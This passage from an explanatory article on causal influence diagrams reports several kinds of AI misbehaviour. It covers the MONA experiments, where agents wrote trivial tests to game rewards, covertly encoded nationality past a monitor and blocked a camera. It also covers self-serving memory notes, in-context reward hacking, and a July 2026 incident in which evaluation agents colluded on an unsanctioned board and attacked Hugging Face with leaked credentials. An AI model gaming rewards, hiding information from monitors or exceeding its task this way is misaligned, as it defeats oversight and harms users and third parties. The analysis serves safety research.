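The proof uses the path criterion from the recommender example. For an ordinary agent, the path a_i → s_i → … → s_j → r_j runs through any later state s_j to the utility node r_j. For a MONA agent, no utility node lies downstream of s_{i+1}, so no such path exists. The theorem rules out the later incentives for MONA, but shows only that they are possible for an ordinary agent.

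A MONA agent has an incentive on r_i^A, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Like the redesigned recommender, it can also change later states as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe that recommender as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

### Writing tests and then code

For the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it in the prompt to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score counted toward the reward for writing the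 tests.

In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests but lower scores on separate, high-quality ones. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. A correct program would also have passed the ordinary model's tests, but the reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sorting raised the reward by 0.016.

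It is less clear why MONA avoided trivial tests. The podcast host Filan (2025), interviewing the co-author David Lindner, pointed out that a trivial test can be correct. If the grader checked only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score equally and MONA would not favor either. Trivial tests might even score higher, because a complicated test is easier to get wrong. Under the grading rules, one wrong expected output among ten otherwise good tests lowers the average from 1 to 0.93.

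Lindner replied that the grader probably also gave higher rewards to comprehensive tests, although its instructions didn't ask for this, and that a human overseer would do the same. He added that a model is unlikely to start out writing trivial tests, and that training wouldn't push it towards them unless they were rewarded. The experiment therefore relies on a grader that can to some extent distinguish good tests from bad ones, even if it could never detect the full exploit.

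### A channel that stays open

In another experiment, the model reads a loan application and writes a summary, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. It is not supposed to consider nationality. A monitoring model reads the summary and deducts reward for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

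The diagram contains the path nationality → summary → decision → reward. Under both training methods, the summary can pass information from the first step to the second. Ordinary training rewards the first step for the quality of the final decision, so the model gets more reward if its summary conveys nationality in a way the monitor misses. It learned to do this through subtle differences in wording. Its decisions became almost perfect, while the average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

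To check that nationality caused these decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with either version, so it was not using nationality. It could still have included nationality in its summary, but training did not reward the summary step for doing so.

The deciding step does gain by reading any trace of nationality in the summary. Filan raised the possibility that a model might leave such traces by accident, by writing slightly differently about Welsh and English applicants. Lindner guessed that the model was not good enough at decoding them, or that training was too weak, and accepted that stronger optimisation might change the result. Suppose that a cue matches nationality 80 per cent of the time and is otherwise unrelated to finances. A decision based on it would average 0.6 instead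 of 0.4. A cue that matched less than 70 per cent of the time would not help, because comparing income and expenses would still work better.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether monitoring teaches a model to hide things. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary model still avoided mentioning nationality and passed it on covertly. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

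### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent can collect the reward twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view, then getting both boxes into the hole.

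*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released for agents with small neural networks.

| Training | One box, as intended | Blocked camera | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Heath checked the published results for these networks but did not retrain them. He reran the simpler version of the experiment, which computes the best action for every state without a neural network.

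The setup helped MONA considerably because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the overseer knew exactly which moves were useful. When the researchers added noise to the approval, a fully myopic agent performed the task less reliably. Letting it optimise over several steps restored its performance, but longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. If blocking the camera required more boxes, and therefore more steps, the horizon could be longer before the agent found the exploit.

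To separate the incentive from the agent's habits, Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent learned to stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

A fourth environment gave an inconclusive result. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they settled on competing up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training did not produce the expected exploit, the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning setup, in which both agents were learning at the same time over long episodes.

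### Approval that depends on outcomes

The theorem requires that no arrow run from later states to r_i^A. The overseer can look at the immediate result of an action, such as which page opened after a click, because that belongs to the same step. If the approval also depends on how the task turned out, the diagram again contains the path through later states.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the resulting score as approval. Because the frozen copy did not learn, the model could no longer coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions. But it still learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality, and changing the nationality changed the decisions, as before.

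They list six ways to form approval, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Which exploits can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | Few, because the action must help with the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful it will be to the agent | Few, because the overseer must see why it helps |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor expects to score well, even if the overseer does not understand them |
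| Finishes the task in a simulator | Those the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real | The same ones as in ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and treat the scores in their main experiments as examples of it.

The overseer's approval can depend on an action's outcome even if the overseer has only predicted that outcome. Filan describes an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will sell because it is effective propaganda. In Filan's own example, an AI system sets up a company whose workings the overseer cannot follow. The overseer can predict that the company will meet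 its profit target, but not that it will do so by harmful means.

The danger is an overseer who foresees the high score but not the harm, and who may therefore approve the first step. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner accepts this but thinks such cases are uncommon when a person imagines the consequences, because predicting the score usually requires understanding the plan. He agrees that a prediction market could fail in this way. A market forecasts the score, but its price does not show how traders expect that score to come about.

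### Paths through the training process

The theorem analyses one action at a time, but the same network usually chooses all of them. Because the weights are shared, what the model learns at one step can change its behaviour at another. In the programming task, the penalty on long programs might teach the model to write briefly in general, which could make its tests less thorough. This would be a side effect, because training would not favour less thorough tests for raising the program's score. The grader could correct it only by giving such tests lower scores.

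Reusing data from MONA training can restore the incentive to write trivial tests, because choosing the data by the second step's reward lets that reward influence the first step. Suppose developers collect complete records of MONA training, keep those in which the program scored best, and train the model to imitate both steps. Programs score 1.00 in the records with trivial tests and 0.70 in those with thorough tests, so the model learns to write trivial tests.

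Selecting between training runs has the same effect as in population-based training. If developers train several MONA models and keep the one with the highest total reward, a model that happens to write trivial tests and scores 1.08 beats one that scores 0.79. A trustworthy separate evaluation would prevent this, but MONA is meant for tasks where developers do not have one.

These three possibilities follow from the graph, and the MONA experiments did not test them. A developer who relies on the theorem must therefore also check how the data and the final model were chosen.

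### What MONA does not guarantee

An agent may still carry out a multi-step hack by accident. Its first action might win approval for some other reason and leave it in a position where the exploit is its best next move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore could not prove that myopic training excludes any particular class of hacks. Looking further ahead also does not always increase reward. They construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the better long-term route looks better at first and worse soon afterwards.

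Single-step hacks also remain possible. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty on length outweighed any reward gained this way. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, and advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate. Lindner suggests, for example, judging a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. A longer step gives the agent more room both to find good strategies and to mislead the overseer.

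Training that ignores later rewards can still produce an agent that plans ahead. In the blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that an agent might have goals that differ from its reward, like the mouse that learned to seek the right-hand square. Such an agent could reason about its situation and take a single action that commits its future selves to its plan. The training doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that performs well at each step might also do it.

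### The cost of relying on foresight

An agent trained with MONA can learn a plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and was excellent, but a human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

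Filan thinks the example overstates how much performance would be lost. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and many other surprising computer moves make sense to people after about ten more moves. He proposes training a Go program using a strong amateur's evaluations as the approval signal, to measure how far the program can surpass its overseer. Lindner expects that it could become much better than the amateur, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. For example, he often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself.

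The paper gives two results on what MONA can achieve in principle. If approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the agent always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert from every state. If approval instead equals the reward an optimal policy would go on to earn, MONA's policy is itself optimal.

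The second result offers limited reassurance, because "optimal" means optimal for the reward as written. In Camera Dropbox, the policy that earns the most of this reward blocks the camera, so approval based on that policy would teach MONA to block it too. MONA can be safer than ordinary training only if the overseer's foresight differs from a perfect prediction of reward.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often plans the overseer can't understand are good. Suppose the overseer understands a plan worth 0.6, while ordinary training finds an incomprehensible one that scores 0.9. MONA does 0.3 worse if that score is genuine and 0.6 better if the plan is a hack worth nothing. The two methods break even when two thirds of such plans are genuine. The required share would be higher if a hack could also do serious damage.

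In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. In the comments on the blog post, one of them says that most of the team has moved on to other work and would welcome experiments in more realistic settings.

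Heath tried replacing the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with learned approval. He trained one classifier to recognise steps from intended behaviour and another to recognise steps from hacks, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. This requires examples already labelled as hacks, which are easy to get in a gridworld but would be unavailable where people cannot detect the hacking. His best agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

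The result is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of his settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training could make it competent or teach it to block the camera.

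## An assistant that keeps memory between sessions

MONA keeps later rewards from shaping how an agent learns an earlier step, but the earlier step can still affect what happens later. Notes that an assistant writes for its future sessions are meant to have such an effect. Suppose a language-model assistant helps someone with a weekly report. It can save notes to a file at the end of each session, and it reads the file at the start of the next. The user rates every session.

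The graph of a single session has three nodes: the user's request Q₁, the assistant's behaviour D₁ and the rating U₁. Its arrows are Q₁ → D₁, Q₁ → U₁ and D₁ → U₁. Unrolling the graph over two sessions adds Q₂, D₂ and U₂, and a node M₁ for the file's contents between sessions. The arrows D₁ → M₁ and M₁ → D₂ form an information channel, and D₂ → U₂ extends it to the second rating. The log shared by the day and night controllers had the same structure, but here one model makes both decisions.

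### When leaving a note pays

Suppose the assistant can either just work or spend part of the session writing a self-serving note, such as "this user gives top ratings when I agree with their plan". The ratings below are illustrative.

| First session | Rating now | Rating next session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Self-serving note | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

An assistant optimised for each session separately chooses plain work, because 1.0 is more than 0.9, while one optimised for the total leaves the note. If a discount factor γ multiplies the later rating, the note is the better choice when 0.9 + 0.8γ > 1 + 0.5γ, or γ > 1/3.

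If leaving the note doesn't lower the first session's rating, both options earn 1.0 in that session, and the per-session assistant has no incentive to leave the note or to avoid leaving it. A quirk of its training or a phrase in its instructions may determine what it does. The assistant can therefore influence later sessions through its memory without having an incentive to do so. If it left such notes in half its sessions, the sessions that followed would average 0.65 instead of 0.5, and a company that picked the version with the best long-run ratings would favour versions that leave notes.

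A useful note, such as a record of where the user keeps the sales figures, could have the same effect on the ratings, lowering the current one by 0.1 and raising next week's by 0.3. Optimising each session separately discourages both notes, because both raise the later rating through the same causal path. An overseer could use MONA's method to encourage the useful note, by reading each note as soon as the assistant writes it and giving good notes an approval score above 0.1. This works only if the overseer can tell the two kinds of note apart.

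### What else outlasts a session

Deleting the file would not cut every path between the sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that can survive, including task lists, permissions, login credentials, conditions that trigger the agent later, and commitments in the outside world, such as a half-finished purchase. Documents the assistant edited also survive, as do the user's opinions and habits. If developers retrain the model on its session logs, the first session can also affect the second through the weights.

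Ding and colleagues argue that designers usually reason about the safety of a language-model agent as if it reset after every task. Under that assumption, designers only have to check that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls. But if state persists, an attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect weeks later, when the prompt looks harmless. A saved credential can also keep giving access after the user meant that access to end. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving such state than to controlling or undoing it.

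### Several decisions with limited memory

*Agent Incentives* gives criteria for value of information and response incentives in diagrams with a single decision. These criteria still apply to one session if the policies of all the other sessions are held fixed, as with the night controller. But the results hold only for those policies, and when the same model runs every session, any change in its training can alter all of those policies.

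If both decisions are open, a later session can make up for what an earlier one ignored. Suppose a request names one of two files, and both Monday's and Tuesday's sessions can read it. Tuesday's session earns a rating of 1 for naming the right file. Reading the request on Monday then has no value, although an open path connects the request to the rating. The single-decision completeness proof constructs a model in which the agent has to use what it observed. That construction fails here because Tuesday's session can observe the same thing.

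*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repairs the proof. In the assistant example, the repair gives Monday's session a task that Tuesday's session cannot do. Each file contains a random bit, and Monday's note determines which file opens on Tuesday. Tuesday's session names a file and states a bit for it. It earns 1 if the bit is correct for that file and another 1 if the file is the one requested.

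If Monday's session reads the request, the sessions always earn 2. If it doesn't, it opens the wrong file half the time. When that happens, Tuesday's session does best to name the requested file and guess its bit, which earns 1.5 on average. The overall average falls to 1.75, so reading the request is worth 0.25 to Monday's session.

Van Merwijk and colleagues use limited-memory influence diagrams, in which a decision can depend on the past only through arrows the modeller has drawn. Modellers had often assumed that a decision-maker remembers every earlier decision and observation. The limited-memory version suits an assistant that knows about Monday's session only through a file.

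Their criterion requires the diagram to be soluble. To check this, one gives each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, which stands for the rule followed at that decision. The diagram is soluble if some ordering of the decisions satisfies

Π_{<i} ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | Fa(Dᵢ)

for every i. Here Π_{<i} is the set of rules for the earlier decisions, U(Dᵢ) is the set of utility nodes downstream of Dᵢ, and Fa(Dᵢ) is Dᵢ together with its observations. Tuesday's session can then choose optimally without knowing what rule Monday's session followed.

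In a soluble diagram, the test again uses the minimal reduction, but one has to recheck the remaining links after each deletion, because removing one link can make another useless. The order of deletions does not affect the result. An observation X can have value for a decision D if and only if the link X → D survives. The theorem covers observations of ordinary variables but not memories of past decisions. For example, in a graph with the links D → D′, D′ → U and D → U, the link D → D′ survives even though remembering D is worth nothing, because the agent can choose the best value of D in advance.

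Notes can easily make a diagram insoluble. Suppose Monday's session learns whether the user wants British or American spelling, each equally likely, and leaves a one-character note. Tuesday's session sees only the note and scores 1 for using the right spelling. The note raises Tuesday's best expected score from 0.5 to 1, but a "1" could stand for either spelling, so Tuesday's session can't interpret it without knowing the rule Monday's session used to write it. If Tuesday's session could read Monday's request, the diagram would be soluble and the note redundant.

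Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) use an abstract version of this example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. A 2020 criterion by Lee and Bareinboim can rule out value of information in some insoluble diagrams, but nobody had proved it complete. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but leave open whether the whole criterion is complete. Their proof has to limit how much information an intermediate decision can pass on, because if a note could carry the whole answer, the assistant would not need to look at the original evidence in the next session.

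These results concern the value of information. For diagrams with several decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues leave response incentives and instrumental control incentives to future work. A developer therefore has no equally general test for whether an assistant gains by shaping its own later sessions, and has to either hold the later policies fixed or calculate the answer numerically.

### Solving the sessions one at a time

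Benthall and Lujan ask when a modeller can solve parts of a decision model separately. They split the model at a bridge, the set of variables the two parts share, such as the note file. If the later session's decision and observations d-separate the bridge from the later utility, the modeller can find the best later policy for each state of the bridge and use the results to choose the earlier policy. With 100 possible policies per session and ten possible notes, this takes about 1,100 evaluations instead of 10,000.

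Solving the sessions separately does not isolate them, because an assistant that maximises total value still counts the second session's value when it chooses what to do in the first. It therefore prefers the self-serving note.

The bridge may need to contain more than the notes. Benthall and Lujan describe a consumer whose past spending forms a habit, so that the same spending later brings less satisfaction. Savings alone then don't summarise the past, so the bridge must include the habit too. Similarly, if flattery on Monday leads the user to expect flattery on Tuesday, the user's expectations belong in the bridge. Benthall and Lujan's condition for solving the sessions separately then fails unless the assistant can observe those expectations in Tuesday's session.

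Benthall and Lujan also model remembering as a decision. In one of their examples, the agent chooses how much noise, r, to allow in its memory and incurs a penalty of 1/r, which is larger for a more accurate memory. The usual models of partially observed environments instead assume that the agent keeps a correct summary of everything it has seen.

### Feedback loops without retraining

A language model with frozen weights can still adapt if the results of its earlier outputs return to its context, unlike the frozen mouse in the gridworld, which went right even after someone moved the cheese. Researchers call one harmful form of this adaptation in-context reward hacking, in which the model exploits flawed feedback. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, traces the idea to 2024 work by McKee-Reid and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues.

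*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an agent that reads its own earlier outputs and makes its social media posts more toxic to gain engagement. The path runs from one post, through engagement and the agent's context, to the next post. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes a loop in which one model repeatedly revises its work and another scores it. The scores can keep rising while the true quality falls.

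The problem persists in newer models. *COBALT* gave models incorrect test cases as feedback on their programs, so a model with a correct program had to keep it despite the failed tests. Even the latest models tested produced a considerable number of hacks, and training on faulty feedback prevented only some of them.

These loops can end when the context is cleared, but a memory store carries them into later sessions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore treat memory as one of the agent's changeable parts, alongside its model, tools and workflow. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. When they then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of successful attacks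 rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although its weights had not changed.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 cases covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One agent, for example, told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. The researchers wrote the histories, so the percentage does not show how often ordinary use would produce such histories. They report similar results from simulating the earlier conversations in full.

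A memory system that records which actions earned high ratings can create the same path as the self-serving note, even if the assistant planned nothing in earlier sessions.

### How irrelevant memories change decisions

The coding experiment compared an agent with saved strategies to one without, so the extra text alone might have caused some of the change. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They ran each model with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's private life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, so the comparison is an intervention on M₁.

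In one scenario, the assistant has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory records that the user skims novels. The assistant may then choose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. Across 105 such scenarios and eight models, neutral memories shifted 5 to 12 per cent of the important tool settings towards worse values, while memories that showed a trait shifted 38 to 83 per cent.

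These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote each scenario to increase the effect on GPT-5.2. The memories also often shared words with the tool settings. To remove this overlap, the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios. After the swap, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 per cent for GPT-5.4.

The user's reading habits are nonrequisite for the catalogue merge because they carry no information about which check is better. The graph therefore rules out a response incentive. But the models respond to those habits anyway because they are not optimal, so a developer who relied on the graph alone would miss the problem.

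Memory software can make the mistake more likely. Dabas and colleagues found that three widely used systems often stored a preference without its context, as a general instruction. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can have a similar effect. "Wants short answers while travelling" might become "wants short answers", and later "dislikes detail".

Stored memories can also make a model more likely to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models and three memory systems, and found that models did this more often with a memory system than with the plain chat history. The step that extracts memories from conversations accounted for a substantial part of the increase. *PersistBench* (2026) found that turning memory off greatly reduced such agreement but left an average failure rate of about 30 per cent. Some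 of the remaining failures may be measurement errors, because the model judging the answers had access to the memories even when the model writing the answers did not.

*DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that remembered details about a user also shift models' written reasoning on questions with no checkable answer, by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations depending on the model. It tested only single replies, so it does not show whether the shifts grow over many sessions. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses pairs of counterfactual runs to score how a memory changes both the agent's next action and the later outcome. In the assistant's graph, the two scores correspond to M₁ → D₂ and M₁ → D₂ → U₂.

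### Agents that draw their own diagrams

An agent might avoid some of these errors by working out the consequences of an action before taking it. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* tests this with a three-step method:

1. The model reads the task and builds a causal influence diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. A checking function reports errors such as cycles.
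2. The researchers' program turns the diagram into text and puts it in the prompt. The model identifies where it is in the diagram and considers the likely consequences before it acts.
3. After each action, the model can update the diagram with what it has learned.

The researchers tested the method on 4,050 cases of harmful code. GPT-4o refused 47 per cent of them with the method, compared with 31 per cent when a prompt only told it to watch for risks. It still carried out the harmful action in 42 per cent of cases, down from 54 per cent.

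Updating the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through a task. In one phone task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages reveal that the friend is planning a theft. Agents refused 80 per cent of risky phone tasks of this general kind with updating and 37 per cent without it. Updating made almost no difference for the harmful code, where the danger was visible from the start.

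The method roughly triples the cost of each action, although a cheaper model can draw the diagrams with similar results on the code tests. Some agents also completed fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for consent before reading messages.

The diagram's accuracy depends on the model that draws it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added wrong nodes when a message contained hidden malicious instructions, so an attacker could corrupt the diagram meant to protect the agent. In ten tasks with hidden instructions, GPT-4o resisted them in seven with the method and one without it, while Qwen resisted them in three either way.

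All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and none of the tests involved memory between sessions. To save money, the researchers suggest adapting diagrams from earlier tasks. A saved diagram would itself be persistent state, and an error in it could cause mistakes in every later session that reused it.

### Restricting what memory can do

Developers can also change the graph by limiting what the assistant writes or reads. The table compares four designs.

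| Design | Arrow removed | Usefulness lost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each session | M₁ → D₂ | All continuity | Effects on the user and on outside files |
| Read-only memory | D₁ → M₁ | Learning from experience | Misuse of existing notes |
| Provenance records | M₁ → D₂, but only for notes that fail a check | Time and computing power | Notes that wrongly pass |
| Separate stores | Arrows from one task's notes to another task's decisions | Helpful knowledge from other tasks | Notes within one task |

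A reset removes the advantage of the self-serving note. Writing the note still lowers the total by 0.1, but the next session earns 0.5 whatever the note said, so the total is 1.4, compared with 1.5 for plain work. The reset has to cover everything the next session reads. *Layered Mutability* (2026) restored an agent's original description of itself but left 50 accumulated memories in place, and the agent's answers remained far from the original ones. Clearing the memories as well makes the input identical to the original, so any difference can come only from randomness in the model. However, if a user pastes last week's summary into a new session, the earlier session can influence the new one again.

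If the assistant cannot add its note, read-only memory gives the same totals as a reset, and the assistant can still use facts that the user has entered. *MemEvoBench* (2026) illustrates the possible benefit with an agent that gives safe recommendations when its memory is frozen but can go wrong as misleading experience builds up. Freezing the memory would not have helped in the catalogue example, because the harmless fact about novels was already there. The user also has to keep the memory up to date, and an assistant that proposes changes for the user to approve can still influence the memory through the user.

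Provenance records show where each note came from and what depends on it. They don't remove any arrows by themselves, but they let a person or program find and withdraw a bad note. Suppose an assistant maximises the total rating, and a reviewer removes self-serving notes with probability q before the next session. Leaving such a note then gives an expected total rating of 0.9 + 0.8(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is below 1.5 only if q is above 2/3.

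Withdrawing a note may not be enough if the assistant has already drawn conclusions from it. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that knows its user is free on Friday afternoon and plans a meeting for three o'clock. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. A simple memory system corrects the user's availability but keeps the plan. Their system, StateGraph, checks whether each stored conclusion would still hold without the fact it came from, and withdraws it if not.

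StateGraph scored higher than a competing system at finding the items affected by a change, by 6.9 percentage points for direct consequences and by 26 points for those at least three steps away. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 3,500 for simple retrieval and 90,600 for the competing system. Wang and colleagues wrote all 50 test cases themselves. The method depends on a language model to judge which notes support which conclusions, so a wrong judgement could leave a bad conclusion in place or remove a good one.

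Separate stores would have kept the memory of skimming novels out of the catalogue merge, because the memory came from private life and the merge was work. They would also hide a food allergy mentioned in a private chat from an assistant booking a work dinner. If several agents share a store, splitting it can also cut the arrows between them. But splitting the store doesn't prevent the self-serving note in the weekly report, because the sessions that write and read the note belong to the same task.

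## Agents meant to be separate: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Two sessions of one assistant that share a file serve the same user and task, but agents with separate tasks and scores can also share storage. A multi-agent influence diagram represents such cases by labelling each decision and utility node with the agent it belongs to. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams as probabilistic models, and *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) extends them to interventions and counterfactuals.

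When there are several agents, the best policy for one may depend on the policies of the others. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The two oracles that predicted a bank's failure were in such an equilibrium.

### When one agent's policy matters to another

In Fox's example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker has a degree, then decides whether to hire. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The firm should hire only graduates if only hard workers go to university, and only non-graduates if only lazy workers go. It therefore needs to know the worker's policy to interpret the degree.

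A decision D′ is strategically relevant to a decision D if the best policy at D can depend on the policy at D′. The graphical test gives D′ an extra parent Π′, which stands for its policy, as in the test for solubility. D′ is irrelevant to D if

Π′ ⊥ U(D) | Fa(D),

where U(D) and Fa(D) have the same meanings as in that test, except that U(D) includes only the utility nodes of the agent that makes decision D. In the hiring example, the path to check is Π′ → degree ← temperament → firm's payoff. The degree is a collider and the firm observes it, so the path is open and the worker's policy is relevant. If the firm could also observe the worker's temperament, that would block the path.

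Strategic relevance also determines which parts of a diagram, called subgames, can be solved separately. A subgame must include every decision that is strategically relevant to the decisions inside it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates the older version of subgames, used for game trees, with a country that may commit itself to retaliating against an attack. If it does, an adversary gets −1,000 by attacking and −1 by holding back. Otherwise, the adversary gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back.

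An adversary that can see whether the country has committed should attack only if it has not, whatever the country's policy. The adversary's decision is therefore a subgame, so one can solve it first and use the answer to find the country's best choice. An adversary that cannot see the commitment has to guess the country's policy, so its decision is not a subgame. Fox finds that using the subgames of an influence diagram can, in the best case, find an equilibrium exponentially faster than using the game tree.

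### Two agents and a shared store

Suppose two agents work on copies of the same problem, and exactly one of two methods solves it, with equal probability for each method. Each agent scores 1 for using the right method. Agent 1 knows which method works, but agent 2 does not. Without a shared store, agent 2 scores 0.5 on average, and neither agent's policy is relevant to the other.

Adding a store that agent 1 writes to and agent 2 reads makes agent 1's policy relevant to agent 2. If agent 1's notes always name the right method, agent 2 should follow them and will score 1. If the notes name the wrong method 80 per cent of the time, agent 2 should do the opposite and will score 0.8. Like the day controller with its log, agent 1 has no incentive to write either accurate or misleading notes, unless agent 2 can write a useful reply before agent 1 finishes.

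| Shared store | Is agent 1's policy relevant to agent 2? | Is agent 2's policy relevant to agent 1? | How to solve the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Each agent separately |
| Agent 1 writes, agent 2 reads | Yes | No | Agent 1 first, then agent 2 |
| Both write and read | Yes | Yes | Both together |

An agent can lack isolation even when one can solve its part of the graph separately. Suppose agent 1 deletes a program that agent 2 needs, and agent 2 can see that it is missing. Agent 2 can choose the best remaining option without knowing agent 1's policy, so that policy is not strategically relevant to agent 2's decision. But the deletion still lowers agent 2's score, so agent 2 lacks inward isolation.

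### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They also ran with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

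Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

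According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes, after finding that they could leave data there for others to read. Many of the agents that did so had tasks that may have been impossible. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed through the service came from this group.

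The agents used the board to pool their findings, assign work and share login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. On 10 July, one agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

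Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this rarely stopped them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

### The assumed graph and the actual one

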